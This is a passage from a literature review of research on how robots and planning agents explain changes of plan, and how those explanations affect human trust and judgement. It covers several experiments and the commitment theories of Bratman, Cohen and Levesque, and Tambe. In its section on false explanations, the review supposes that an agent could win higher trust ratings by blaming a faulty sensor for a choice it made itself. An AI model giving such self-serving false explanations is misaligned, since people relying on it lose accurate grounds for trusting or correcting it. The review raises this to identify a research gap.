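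Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the algorithm treats a change as expected once the robot has explained it, even if the same change later happens for a different reason. Suppose the hospital robot turns from the corridor to the lift and explains that the corridor is locked. If it makes the same turn a week later because someone has changed its destination, it will stay silent. The second algorithm has a related gap, because it examines the current plan but not the one the robot gave up. Wang and colleagues have built both algorithms into a simulated household robot but have not yet tested the resulting explanations on people.

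### How people explain a difference between plans

Researchers can also find out what a good explanation contains by asking people to write one. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four planning problems, each with its best plan. The researchers then added a constraint that ruled out the best plan, and asked why the new plan was worse or why no plan would work any more. They asked two such questions for each problem and collected 160 explanations.

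In one problem, a driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. Driving from the depot to the grocer takes 10 minutes, from the grocer to the butcher 15, and from the depot straight to the butcher 20. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and finish after 25 minutes. An unrefrigerated truck must visit the butcher first and finishes after 35 minutes. Participants had to explain the difference.

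Krarup and colleagues analysed the answers in terms of abstraction, which means simplifying a problem by removing some of its details. If removing a detail makes the two plans equally good, that detail accounts for the difference between them. They measure this with the degree of convergence:

Convergence = 1 − (difference in cost after the abstraction ÷ difference in cost before it)

In the delivery problem, the difference in driving time is 10 minutes. Without the rule about spoiled meat, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, so the difference falls to zero and convergence is 1. A second measure, perturbation, is the change in the original plan's cost under the abstraction, divided by that cost. Here it is 0, because the refrigerated truck's plan stays the same. In a problem about a satellite with two cameras, dropping the need to calibrate them would make the two plans equally long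 but would also improve the original.

Krarup and colleagues could match 151 of the 160 explanations (94%) to at least one abstraction, meaning that the writer had picked out a few features of the problem and left out the rest. This test is easy to pass, since an explanation only has to mention almost any removable feature. The split between causes and descriptions is more informative: 123 explanations gave a cause for the difference between the plans, while the other 37 only described it, for example by observing that one plan had more steps.

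People were less reliable at choosing the right cause, even with the full problem in front of them. Of the 265 factors they cited, 159 accounted for the whole difference, 58 for part of it, and 48 for none of it. In the satellite problem, many blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate the second camera, although the satellite could do this in parallel with other actions.

From these results, Krarup and colleagues recommend that an automatic explanation be minimal, draw on information in the task description and the plans, and cite factors that remove the whole difference while leaving the original plan's cost unchanged. The evidence for minimal explanations is the weakest, because they had expected most people to cite a single factor and only 71 of the 151 did. Requiring an explanation to account for the whole difference would exclude the irrelevant factors that people cited, which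 is a stronger justification than human habit.

The constraints in this study resemble obstacles that might arise during a task. A driver whose refrigerated truck breaks down faces the same problem as one who is not allowed to use it. But the participants already knew about the constraint, and Krarup and colleagues assume that repeating it doesn't help. Someone waiting for a delivery may not know that the truck has broken down, and would need to hear that first.

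### Preferences without a task

These surveys agree where they overlap. Participants in the surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Han, Phillips and Yanco wanted robots to explain surprising behaviour briefly. Wang's participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that named the deciding circumstance, and Krarup's participants usually tried to name it in a couple of sentences.

None of the participants depended on the agent. They were reading descriptions, watching videos or solving puzzles, and had no other work for an explanation to interrupt. They also encountered only a few surprises. Someone who supervises a robot all day might want far fewer explanations, just as busy flight crews skip callouts that their own procedures require.

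Winikoff's survey gives a more direct reason for caution, because the explanations people preferred may have made their judgement worse. Winikoff gave one group full explanations during the scenes, another short ones and a third none, and also asked everyone which explanations they preferred. In the drone scene with the low battery, and in one where a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, people preferred the full explanation to the short one. Yet in those scenes, the group that had received full explanations was less confident that the system had acted correctly than the group that had received none, even though the systems had behaved sensibly.

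## Controlled experiments: effects on trust and on judgement

Controlled experiments can compare explained changes with unexplained ones, a comparison that cockpits and software projects don't provide. Most measure trust, usually by asking people to rate it. Others measure judgement by testing whether people can predict the agent, spot its mistakes or choose the better of two policies. An explanation can increase trust without improving judgement, which is no help to people if the agent doesn't deserve their trust.

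### A robot that declines to help

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that changes its priorities mid-task in *When Robots Say No*. Their 38 participants played a 20-minute computer game in which they fought fires in a building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, each player called the robot, but it didn't come because it was helping someone else leave the building, which the player couldn't see. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot couldn't come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot came to help 30 seconds later, and the rest of the game was identical.

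At set points in the game, a screen asked the players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| Moment | Mean trust after "I'm busy" | Mean trust after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. But the players who received it later regained nearly all of their lost trust, while the others regained only about half, and the difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and think about the reason later. If so, an experiment that measures trust only immediately after the explanation could miss most of the benefit.

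A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Average trust fell by 6.4 points (from 70.6 to 64.2) among players who saw "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points (from 72.2 to 66.4) among those who received the explanation. The two falls were nearly equal, but Webb and colleagues count the result in favour of the explanation because only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant.

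It is also unclear which part of the message helped. The words "right now" and "first" imply that the robot will come later, so the longer message gave players both the reason for the change and what it meant for them. "I'm busy" is also rather curt. A third group with a message such as "I can't come now, but I'll be there in half a minute" would have shown how much of the recovery depended on the reason.

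### Leaving the planned path

*Explanations and trust* (2023) describes an experiment in which people knew the robot's plan, unlike in the firefighting game, where the robot never told players its plan. The 148 participants watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing, where the researchers tested four kinds of explanation for the departure. Trust fell after the robot left its path, and participants held the robot more responsible and the human less. Trust fell least when the robot's explanation of why it had left the path showed that it was aware of its surroundings. This fits the surveys, in which people preferred explanations that named the deciding circumstance.

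Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied household robots that cannot do what someone has asked and do something else instead, which the researchers call a repair. In one of their six written scenarios, a person asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Someone else has told it to keep the counter clear because of wet paint, so the robot puts the groceries on the table. Each of the 162 online participants read four versions of one scenario and judged the robot's action and explanation in each version.

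| Version | Responses calling the action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing and explains nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, with only the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with the reasons for the conflict and for the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust was significantly higher in all three versions with a repair than when the robot did nothing. The robot that did nothing also gave no explanation, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of explaining. Among the three versions with a repair, trust was higher when the robot gave its reasons than when it named only the type of conflict, such as a clash with an existing rule. One participant who read the vaguer version wanted to know which rule, and why.

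The explanations also changed people's opinion of the action itself. Participants called the repair appropriate in 76.5% of responses to the fullest explanation, compared with 47.5% for the vaguest. This is reasonable, since someone who doesn't know about the wet paint can't tell whether the table was a sensible choice. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each participant read all four versions in random order, so some had already learned the reason from the full explanation when they judged a vaguer one.

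Explanations did not make people accept every repair. In another scenario, a robot that was physically unable to walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants thought this inappropriate. They worried about burglars and the dogs running off. In a third scenario, the robot could not go outside to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from a vase in the living room, and 52% objected. These figures combine all three levels of explanation, so they don't show whether a fuller explanation made people more willing to accept a bad repair.

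Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to talk to a physical robot about repairs of this kind, eight for each of three types of risk. The participants gave the robot a task while they were busy with something else, and questioned it afterwards. When the repair endangered children or the security of the home, most wanted the robot to stop and consult them first. When the worst outcome was extra work, they wanted it to go ahead if there would probably be little of it. One participant was happy with a robot that had tidied the toys but sorted them wrongly, but another was frustrated by one that had spilled the groceries while trying to open a door. The researchers collected no trust scores, but the interviews suggest that a good explanation afterwards doesn't make up for failing to ask first when the stakes are high.

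### Obstacles, errors and choices

The effect of an explanation also depends on the cause it gives. *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (Bai and Chen, 2024) studied a navigation task in which a robot departed from a person's instruction. The robot blamed external factors, its own lack of ability or a failure of integrity, or gave no explanation. According to a summary by Webb and colleagues, blaming external factors restored trust the most and admitting a failure of integrity restored it the least.

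*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an error with a deliberate choice. In a computer simulation, 44 students went on two scouting missions through areas that might contain explosives. Half had a virtual human soldier as a guide and half a four-legged robot, both controlled by an experimenter in the next room. The guide said it could detect explosives, and participants were told to stay close to it. During each mission an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. The guide explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger.

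Participants rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, on benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and on integrity (whether it acted on principles they accepted).

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
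| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the guide blamed an error, its ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered, the last two almost to where they had started. When it explained that it had made a choice, its ability rating recovered somewhat, its integrity rating hardly changed and its benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot. Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may simply have come from time passing without another explosion. The error explanation also included the words "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology.

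Explaining the choice did not restore trust. But a scout who learns that the guide will risk an explosion to save time has good reason to trust it less, so the lower rating may be more accurate. The recovery in ability ratings after the error explanation is harder to justify, since a guide whose sensor is too weak to detect one explosive may well miss the next. Some participants blamed the sensor but not the guide, which may be fair but doesn't make the route any safer.

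The robot in the firefighting game had also made a choice, but explaining it helped, perhaps because of who benefited. That robot kept the player waiting for 30 seconds to rescue someone from a burning building, whereas the guide endangered the participant to save time. People seem able to forgive a choice if they agree with the priorities behind it.

This may be one reason why research on trust repair, or restoring trust after an agent has damaged it, has reached no settled conclusion about explanations. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, collected studies of robots that apologised, denied fault, explained or made promises. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reports that they found no consistent effects. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, which compares explanation with apology, denial, compensation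 and silence, still describes the earlier results as mixed. If people respond to what a reason reveals about the agent, explanations should not all be expected to have the same effect.

Given these findings, designers who judge explanations by how much trust they restore will favour ones that attribute the change to a locked door or a faulty sensor over ones that attribute it to the agent's own choice. Yet someone deciding whether to rely on the agent again may most need to know about that choice.

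### Raising trust and improving judgement

Let A be the proportion of an agent's sound changes that a person accepts, and B the proportion of its unsound changes that they accept. An explanation that raises A and B by the same amount makes the person more trusting but no better at telling sound changes from unsound ones. Their judgement improves if A − B increases. An explanation can also do harm by lowering A, much as Winikoff's full explanations made people less confident in systems that had behaved sensibly.

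Solomon and colleagues measured both proportions, using their game with coloured balls and lava. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Each of the five rounds of corrections used one board and was followed by a proposed update. Three groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. A fourth group was told only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the update. All 280 people in the analysis had been warned that updates could make the agent worse.

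Of the three groups that had a choice, one saw the board on which they had just corrected the agent, another saw a board picked at random, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers scored each policy across 18 boards, so they knew which was better overall.

When the update was harmful, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had given feedback on. B was therefore 27.3% in the first group and 58.0% in the second. The first group was also slightly better at recognising helpful updates, so its A was no lower. This made the gap between A and B at least 30 percentage points wider in the first group, which is an improvement in judgement and not just greater caution.

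A score of 42.0% is worse than chance, probably because an update can fix the behaviour a person has just corrected while making the agent worse elsewhere. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent's play on the feedback board but only 65% improved it overall. People were best at judging updates on the feedback board when they saw that board again. They recognised 89.8% of the updates that helped there, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the biggest difference.

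Satisfaction ratings did not reflect these results. The demonstrations received average ratings of 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the board with the biggest difference and 4.61 for the random board, and the differences were not statistically significant. People did rate the feedback board significantly higher on one item, whether the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but seeing this did not help them reject harmful updates. A designer who relied on these ratings would have had more reason to choose the worse demonstration than the better one.

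At the end, participants could earn a bonus based on the score in one more game, which they could either play themselves or leave to their agent. Those who had seen the biggest differences chose the agent most often, although only the comparison with the random-board group was statistically significant. More importantly, among those who had seen the biggest differences, the people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves, a pattern that did not appear in the other groups. This is direct evidence of trust calibration, which is how closely a person's reliance on an agent matches how well the agent performs.

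This has limited implications for a change of plan during a task. The updates came between rounds, when people had time to compare two recordings and nothing else to do. The demonstrations also showed how the agent's behaviour had changed, but not why. And the system found the most revealing board by using the same scoring rule that determined which policy was better. A real system that had such a precise model of its user's preferences could reject harmful updates by itself. One that did not would have to find revealing situations another way, for example by looking for places where the two policies act differently.

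### Describing a policy by its differences from another

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether it is best to describe a new policy only by how it differs from one people already know. Participants first memorised the simple policy of a player called Alice in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid: move up in one half, move down in the other, and stay put if something is in the way. They then predicted what another agent would do at a marked position.

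They had the help of a diagram of yes-or-no questions that led to an answer. Every answer in the complete version was an action, while some in the contrastive version were "same as Alice" instead. The researchers varied the size of both diagrams, so sometimes they were equally large and sometimes one had about twice as many possible answers as the other.

People made predictions faster with the complete diagram when both diagrams were large and when the complete one was smaller. They also found small complete diagrams easier to use than contrastive ones of any size. The contrastive diagram was never significantly better on any measure, even when it was smaller. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Nearly everyone remembered Alice's policy when asked, so forgetting it does not explain these results. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's policy in mind while reading the contrastive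 diagram takes extra effort.

The study excluded 36 of the 87 people recruited because they could not answer the practice questions within two attempts. Those who remained were probably more comfortable with diagrams than most people. The diagrams were also small enough to fit on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive descriptions to do better with policies whose complete description is too large to follow.

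These results are compatible with those of Solomon and colleagues because the tasks were different. Someone choosing between two policies needs to know where they differ, but someone predicting what the new policy will do next only needs to know the new one. These findings also don't undermine Miller's account of contrastive explanation, because the maze diagrams gave no reasons. The results suggest that an agent that switches to a short new plan should describe the whole plan, not just how it differs from the old one.

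### When to explain and how much to include

A complicated change may involve several facts that the person doesn't know. The agent can explain them all at once or spread them over the task. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for spreading them out. The robot works out what plan the person would expect, given what they know, and compares that plan with its own. Before the first action where the two differ, the robot provides just enough facts to make the plan the person expects match its own up to that point. It repeats this whenever the plans differ again.

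The researchers tested the method on people who supervised a simulated Mars rover. The participants' instructions deliberately left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants had to decide whether each of the rover's 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted. One group received the whole explanation at the start, another received it in pieces at arbitrary times, and three groups received it through variants of the new method.

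| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions marked questionable (true number: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In pieces at arbitrary times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In pieces when needed (three variants) | 85.2–87.2% | 4.9–5.3 |

People did best when they received facts as they needed them, and those groups also reported a lower workload. Facts that arrived at arbitrary times led to worse results than the full explanation at the start, so splitting the explanation did not help in itself. The three variants differed in how much of the earlier plan still had to make sense to the person, but their results did not differ significantly.

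The rover in this experiment only appeared to change its plan, because participants expected it to do something else. An agent that does change its plan must also decide when to explain the change. If it learns now that a tunnel is closed but won't reach the tunnel for ten minutes, this result favours waiting to mention it. The case for waiting is weaker if the person could use that time to open the tunnel. The experiment did not test this situation, since participants could not affect the rover's plan.

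An agent that is short of time also has to decide what to mention first. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, rank possible statements by how much they would tell a particular person:

Information in a statement = log P(statement | robot's plan) − log (average of P(statement | plan) over the plans the person considers possible)

P is the probability that the robot would make the statement if it had a given plan, and the average gives more weight to plans the person thinks are more likely. A statement scores highly if it fits the robot's plan but few of the alternatives. In their warehouse example, "I will navigate to the central corridor" gives an onlooker very little information because the robot would pass through the corridor whatever it was doing, whereas "I will grab a red circle" rules out many of the possible plans.

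In each of 12 scenarios, ten people read more and more of a robot's plan and tried to pick the robot's goal from three options. When the most informative actions came first, 85% of their answers were correct after they had read 20% of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half of the plan when it began with the last action, and almost all of it when it began with the first. The sample was tiny, but the differences were statistically significant.

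No plan changed here either, but the principle also applies to plan changes. If the hospital robot finds the corridor locked and announces only that it is turning round, a technician won't know whether it has given up on the delivery. "I'm taking the sample to the laboratory by the lift" is nearly as short and makes clear that the delivery is continuing.

*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, by Nair, Rossi and Rossi, reports an online study from the University of Naples that varied the timing and amount of explanation. Participants watched four videos of a robot handling laundry. In one, a folded cloth comes undone and the robot stops, then hands it to a person to fold. Some participants saw no captions, while others saw short or detailed ones, either throughout or only when something unexpected happened. They then put clips of the video in order and answered questions about the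 robot's intentions, for a total score between 0 and 8.

None of the differences was statistically significant. Only 58 people remained after exclusions, and some groups had fewer than ten. For the video with the change of plan, the average was 7.08 with a detailed caption at the moment of the change and 7.00 with no captions. Nair and colleagues suggest short captions throughout, with a detailed one when the plan changes, but their data give little support for this. The captions also contained no reasons. A typical detailed one was "Placing the cloth on the left side", which viewers could see for themselves. The study therefore shows only that captions of this sort made no detectable difference, which is not evidence that explaining a change of plan is useless.

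### Which experiments could detect misplaced trust

An experiment can detect misplaced trust only if the agent is sometimes wrong, there is a reliable way to tell when it is wrong, and participants are free to withhold their trust. Few of these experiments met all three conditions.

| Experiment | Was the agent ever wrong? | What participants did | Could it detect misplaced trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
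| Webb and colleagues | No | Rated trust | No |
| Lee and colleagues, online | Some repairs were risky or unhelpful | Rated trust and judged each repair | Only partly, as there was no agreed right answer |
| Kox and colleagues | Yes, it led them towards an explosive | Rated trustworthiness | Only partly, as they had to follow the guide |
| Solomon and colleagues | Yes, some updates were harmful | Chose a policy and decided whether to rely on it | Yes |
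| Narayanan and colleagues | No | Predicted actions | No |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues | Yes, in two of 30 actions | Judged each action | Yes, but exclusions removed much of the evidence |
| Persiani and Hellström | No | Guessed goals | No |
| Nair and colleagues | Yes, it dropped its task in one video | Put clips in order | No |

The problem is clearest in the firefighting game. The robot always had an excellent reason for not coming, so more trust was always better. The game also forced players to use the robot for some fires, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if they had a choice. Their result is good evidence that a true explanation can prevent an unfair loss of trust, but it can't show whether the same words would have preserved trust in a robot that had abandoned the player for no good reason.

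The rover experiment could have shown this, because two of the actions really were wrong. But Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded 56 of the 150 participants for failing to identify the inserted actions. This sensibly removed people who weren't paying attention, but it also removed anyone whom the explanations had made too trusting. Each group of 30 lost 10 to 12 people, whichever kind of explanation it received, so explaining things when needed doesn't seem to have made people much less watchful than explaining everything at the start. Every group received an explanation, so the effect of explaining at all remains unknown.

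False explanations are another gap in this research. In the scouting missions, the same kind of explosion happened whichever reason the guide gave, and participants could not check the reason, but their ratings changed a great deal depending on which one they heard. An agent free to choose between the two reasons would get better ratings by blaming its sensor, even when the sensor was not at fault. Showing people what the old and new policies do leaves less room for false explanations, though even an honest demonstration can mislead if it comes from the wrong board.

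A small change to the firefighting game would test whether restored trust shows that an explanation is good. In some games the robot would be rescuing someone when it declined to help, and in others it would be wandering aimlessly. In both cases, some players would hear that it was helping someone evacuate and others only that it was busy. Players could then call the robot or manage without it, and would sometimes find evidence of what it had really been doing. If they still relied on the wandering robot as much as on the rescuing one, even after seeing that evidence, the explanation would have restored their trust but worsened their judgement.

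## Philosophical and logical accounts: when a change is justified and who must be told

The firefighting game was built on the assumption that evacuating someone is a good reason to keep a player waiting. Philosophers and logicians have asked what makes a reason good enough to abandon a plan, and who is entitled to be told about the change. They argue from the purpose of plans and commitments, so they can reach conclusions that trust ratings could not support or refute.

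### Why a plan should resist change

In *Rational Planning Agency*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans settle questions in advance, which suits agents with limited time to think and helps them coordinate with others. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop asking whether to go and start working out how to get there. This saves effort only if the decision stays settled. A review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the requirement as needing a special reason to give up a plan once you have adopted it.

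Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent. A filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. The agent considers options that fit those plans and normally ignores options that conflict with them. But if a conflicting option meets an override condition, which the designer considered important enough to reopen a plan, the agent weighs the option against the plan and may still keep the plan.

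Bratman and colleagues use the example of Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along. They then imagine six versions of what happens next.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | What Rosie does | Was Rosie right about whether to reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper |
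| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, which is slightly better | No, the decision took more time than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, the extra thought changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Uses its own tube | No, a quick comparison would have paid off |
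| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Uses its own tube | Yes, it had more important things to do |

A person can therefore challenge a change of plan by asking whether the agent was right to reconsider or whether it then made the right choice. When Rosie repairs the old tube, she makes the right choice but wastes time reconsidering. If the customer complains about the delay, saying that repair was better than replacement does not address the complaint. An agent with this design could answer the first challenge by citing the override condition that led it to reopen the plan, and the second by citing its comparison of the options. People can also object when an agent fails to reconsider, as Rosie does when a better tube is available and easy to compare.

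No filter can get every case right, because the agent would have to know the result of its deliberation beforehand to tell whether reopening a plan was worthwhile. An agent that reconsiders more readily will waste more time but miss fewer opportunities. Bratman and colleagues accept that even a well-designed agent will sometimes misjudge when to reconsider, so an agent can defend a poor decision by showing that it followed a good general rule. In a later article on the stability of intentions, Bratman argues for limits on this defence for people, who can reflect on what they are doing, but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit artificial planners.

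The Rosie example considers only the robot's own time and results. When other people have built their plans around the agent's, a change burdens them too. The agent therefore has reason to demand more of a new option before reconsidering its plan, and to prefer a replacement that keeps its commitments to them.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, used logic to define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition. Let p be the goal and q the agent's reason for pursuing it. At first, the agent believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It must then keep the goal until it believes one of three things:

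- The goal has been achieved (p is true).
- The goal is impossible (p will never be true).
- The reason for the goal has gone (q is false).

In notation, with B for "the agent believes", ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and □ for "from now on":

Keep p as a goal until B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬q)

The hospital robot's only reason for taking the corridor is to get the sample to the laboratory. If the robot finds the corridor locked, it can abandon that route as impossible. If the technician cancels the request or a nurse has already delivered the sample, the corridor is still usable, but the robot no longer has a reason to take it.

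The list does not include finding a better option. Suppose the corridor is open but so crowded that it would take 8 minutes, while the lift would take 7. The robot can still get through and still has a sample to deliver, so by these rules it should keep to the corridor. It may switch only if q included the belief that the corridor was the quickest route. In that case, a good explanation would include the fact that the robot had chosen the corridor for its speed, which the technician may not have known.

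Levesque and colleagues themselves call this kind of commitment fanatical. They suggest that a better version would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one. A robot would need that exception to abandon a delivery and help evacuate a ward.

The conditions also depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. By this standard, even the autothrottle on flight 1951 was consistent, because it acted on the faulty altimeter reading.

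### What partners owe each other

Levesque and colleagues then ask what changes when two agents pursue a goal together. In their example, two drivers travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. Suppose each merely intends to do their part and knows that the other does too. If A realises they don't know where B lives, A has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Even considerate drivers can misread each other. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead the way. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on.

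A joint commitment adds a duty to inform. A partner who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible stops pursuing it, but must then work to make this mutually believed. Mutual belief means that both partners believe it, each believes the other believes it, and so on. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) extends the duty to a goal that has become irrelevant because the reason for it no longer holds.

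The duty matters because the other partner is still bound by the commitment. B must keep following until both know whether the goal still stands, even if B suspects that A has given up. This makes sense only if B can rely on A to speak up. B can then reasonably treat A's silence as a sign that the goal still stands. An agent that silently gives up a shared goal therefore misleads its partner, even if it never says anything false.

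Only those who share the commitment have this claim on each other. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate their movements but are not a team. In Tambe's version, a joint commitment begins when one member makes a request and all the others confirm it. If a technician asks the hospital robot for a sample and the robot confirms, it must tell the technician if the delivery becomes impossible. It has no such duty to a visitor who steps aside to let it pass, or to the patient whose treatment depends on the result, unless the patient is a party to the agreement. A designer may well decide to inform the patient anyway, but would need a reason from outside this theory.

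The player in the firefighting game had no claim either, because the robot declined the request. Players still regained more trust when they heard the reason, so an agent can have grounds to explain itself even when no agreement requires it to.

The definition requires the robot to make it known that the delivery is impossible, but not to say why. The robot needs to give a reason when the announcement alone would not convince. Levesque and colleagues compare joint commitment to a contract, under which one must do the work and also be prepared to show the other party that it is done. A technician who can see an open corridor may not believe that the delivery is impossible until the robot reports that its motor has failed.

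The definition doesn't set a deadline either. It requires only that the partners eventually reach mutual belief, so a robot that waited until the next morning to tell the technician would still comply. The logic also assumes that partners can always communicate and that an agent never changes its mind once it concludes that a goal is impossible. But a hospital robot may lose its connection, or find the corridor unlocked again ten minutes later.

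### Changing the route but not the goal

When the hospital robot switches from the corridor to the lift, it is still trying to get the sample to the laboratory. That goal has not been achieved or become impossible or irrelevant, so a joint commitment to it gives the robot no duty to mention the switch. If the robot and the technician had jointly committed to a delivery through the corridor, the robot would have to tell the technician, because that joint action is now impossible. The duty depends on how precisely they agreed on the task, and people seldom spell out such details.

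Accounts of shared plans deal with this by making the method part of the agreement. In Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's 1996 SharedPlans theory, as Tambe summarises it, team members must mutually believe in a recipe, a set of steps towards the goal. The recipe can be incomplete and develop as the team works, but the members must agree on their next steps. When one member performs a step alone, the others need only believe that this member has some way of doing it.

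If the technician was going to meet the robot at the corridor door, the robot needs the technician's agreement to change the meeting place, because the meeting is a shared step. If the robot is carrying the sample all the way by itself, it can choose the route without asking. Grosz and Kraus add that each member intends that the others succeed, which gives the robot a reason to tell the technician anything that affects the technician's part. For example, if the technician has to prepare a machine for the sample, the robot should report that the sample will be three minutes late, but it need not mention the lift.

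Tambe also describes a 1995 system by Jennings that has separate joint commitments to the goal and to the recipe, because dropping one calls for different actions from dropping the other. When the hospital robot announces only that it is turning round, a technician still needs to know whether it has dropped the goal or just the recipe.

Tambe's own system, STEAM, coordinates teams of software agents, including the pilots of simulated military helicopters. An earlier version of the pilots relied on hand-written rules for particular situations and often failed. In one case, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, and the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

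STEAM requires agents to agree on team plans and to announce when a plan has ended. If one pilot sees enemy tanks on the route, it broadcasts a single line instead of turning away alone, telling the others that the flight plan is over, that they must evade a tank, and where the tank is. The message includes the tank's position because the designers specified that pilots would need it for the evasion.

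### The cost of announcing everything

A team that announces everything sends far more messages than it needs. Tambe compared three versions of the helicopter team: a cautious one that always communicated, a reckless one that sent very few messages, and a balanced one that weighed the benefits of communicating against the drawbacks. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team to do the same job. With more than six helicopters, it sent so many that the simulation could no longer run in real time.

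The balanced team used a simple rule. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know a fact, M the cost of the confusion that would result, and C the cost of communicating. An agent that speaks costs the team C, while one that stays silent costs it τ × M on average. The agent should therefore speak if:

τ × M > C

Suppose the hospital robot switches to the lift, and a technician who doesn't know this will waste 10 minutes looking for it in the corridor. Telling the technician interrupts their work for 2 minutes, so speaking saves time on average if the chance that they don't know is above 20%. If the chance is 50%, silence wastes 5 minutes on average and the robot should speak. If the chance is only 10%, because the technician is probably following the robot on a live map, silence wastes 1 minute on average and the robot should keep quiet.

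The value of τ depends on what people notice, which we can't derive from logic. Suppose the robot posts a notice on a screen. If the technician overlooked it 62% of the time, as often as pilots overlooked the labels for unexpected mode changes, saying nothing more would still lead to an average loss of 6.2 minutes, so the robot should also speak.

Tambe also extends the rule to cases where the agent is unsure whether the plan has failed. If δ is the probability that it has, and N is the nuisance caused by a false alarm, the agent should announce the failure if:

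δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the corridor is locked, and a false alarm would waste 4 minutes of the technician's time. If τ is also 50%, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 4, so the robot should not announce that it has abandoned the route. STEAM's third option is to warn the others that the plan is under threat. This warning is less useful than a definite announcement if the plan has failed, but Tambe assumes it causes no nuisance if the plan turns out to be fine.

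In tests with four helicopters, the balanced team completed its mission under all six sets of conditions. Its pilots announced reaching points along the route only when visibility was poor, because in good visibility the others could see for themselves. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a necessary message. On another mission, a reckless team managed with only one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that some of the helicopters arrived late at a meeting point. A test in which nothing goes wrong can therefore make staying silent look safer than it is.

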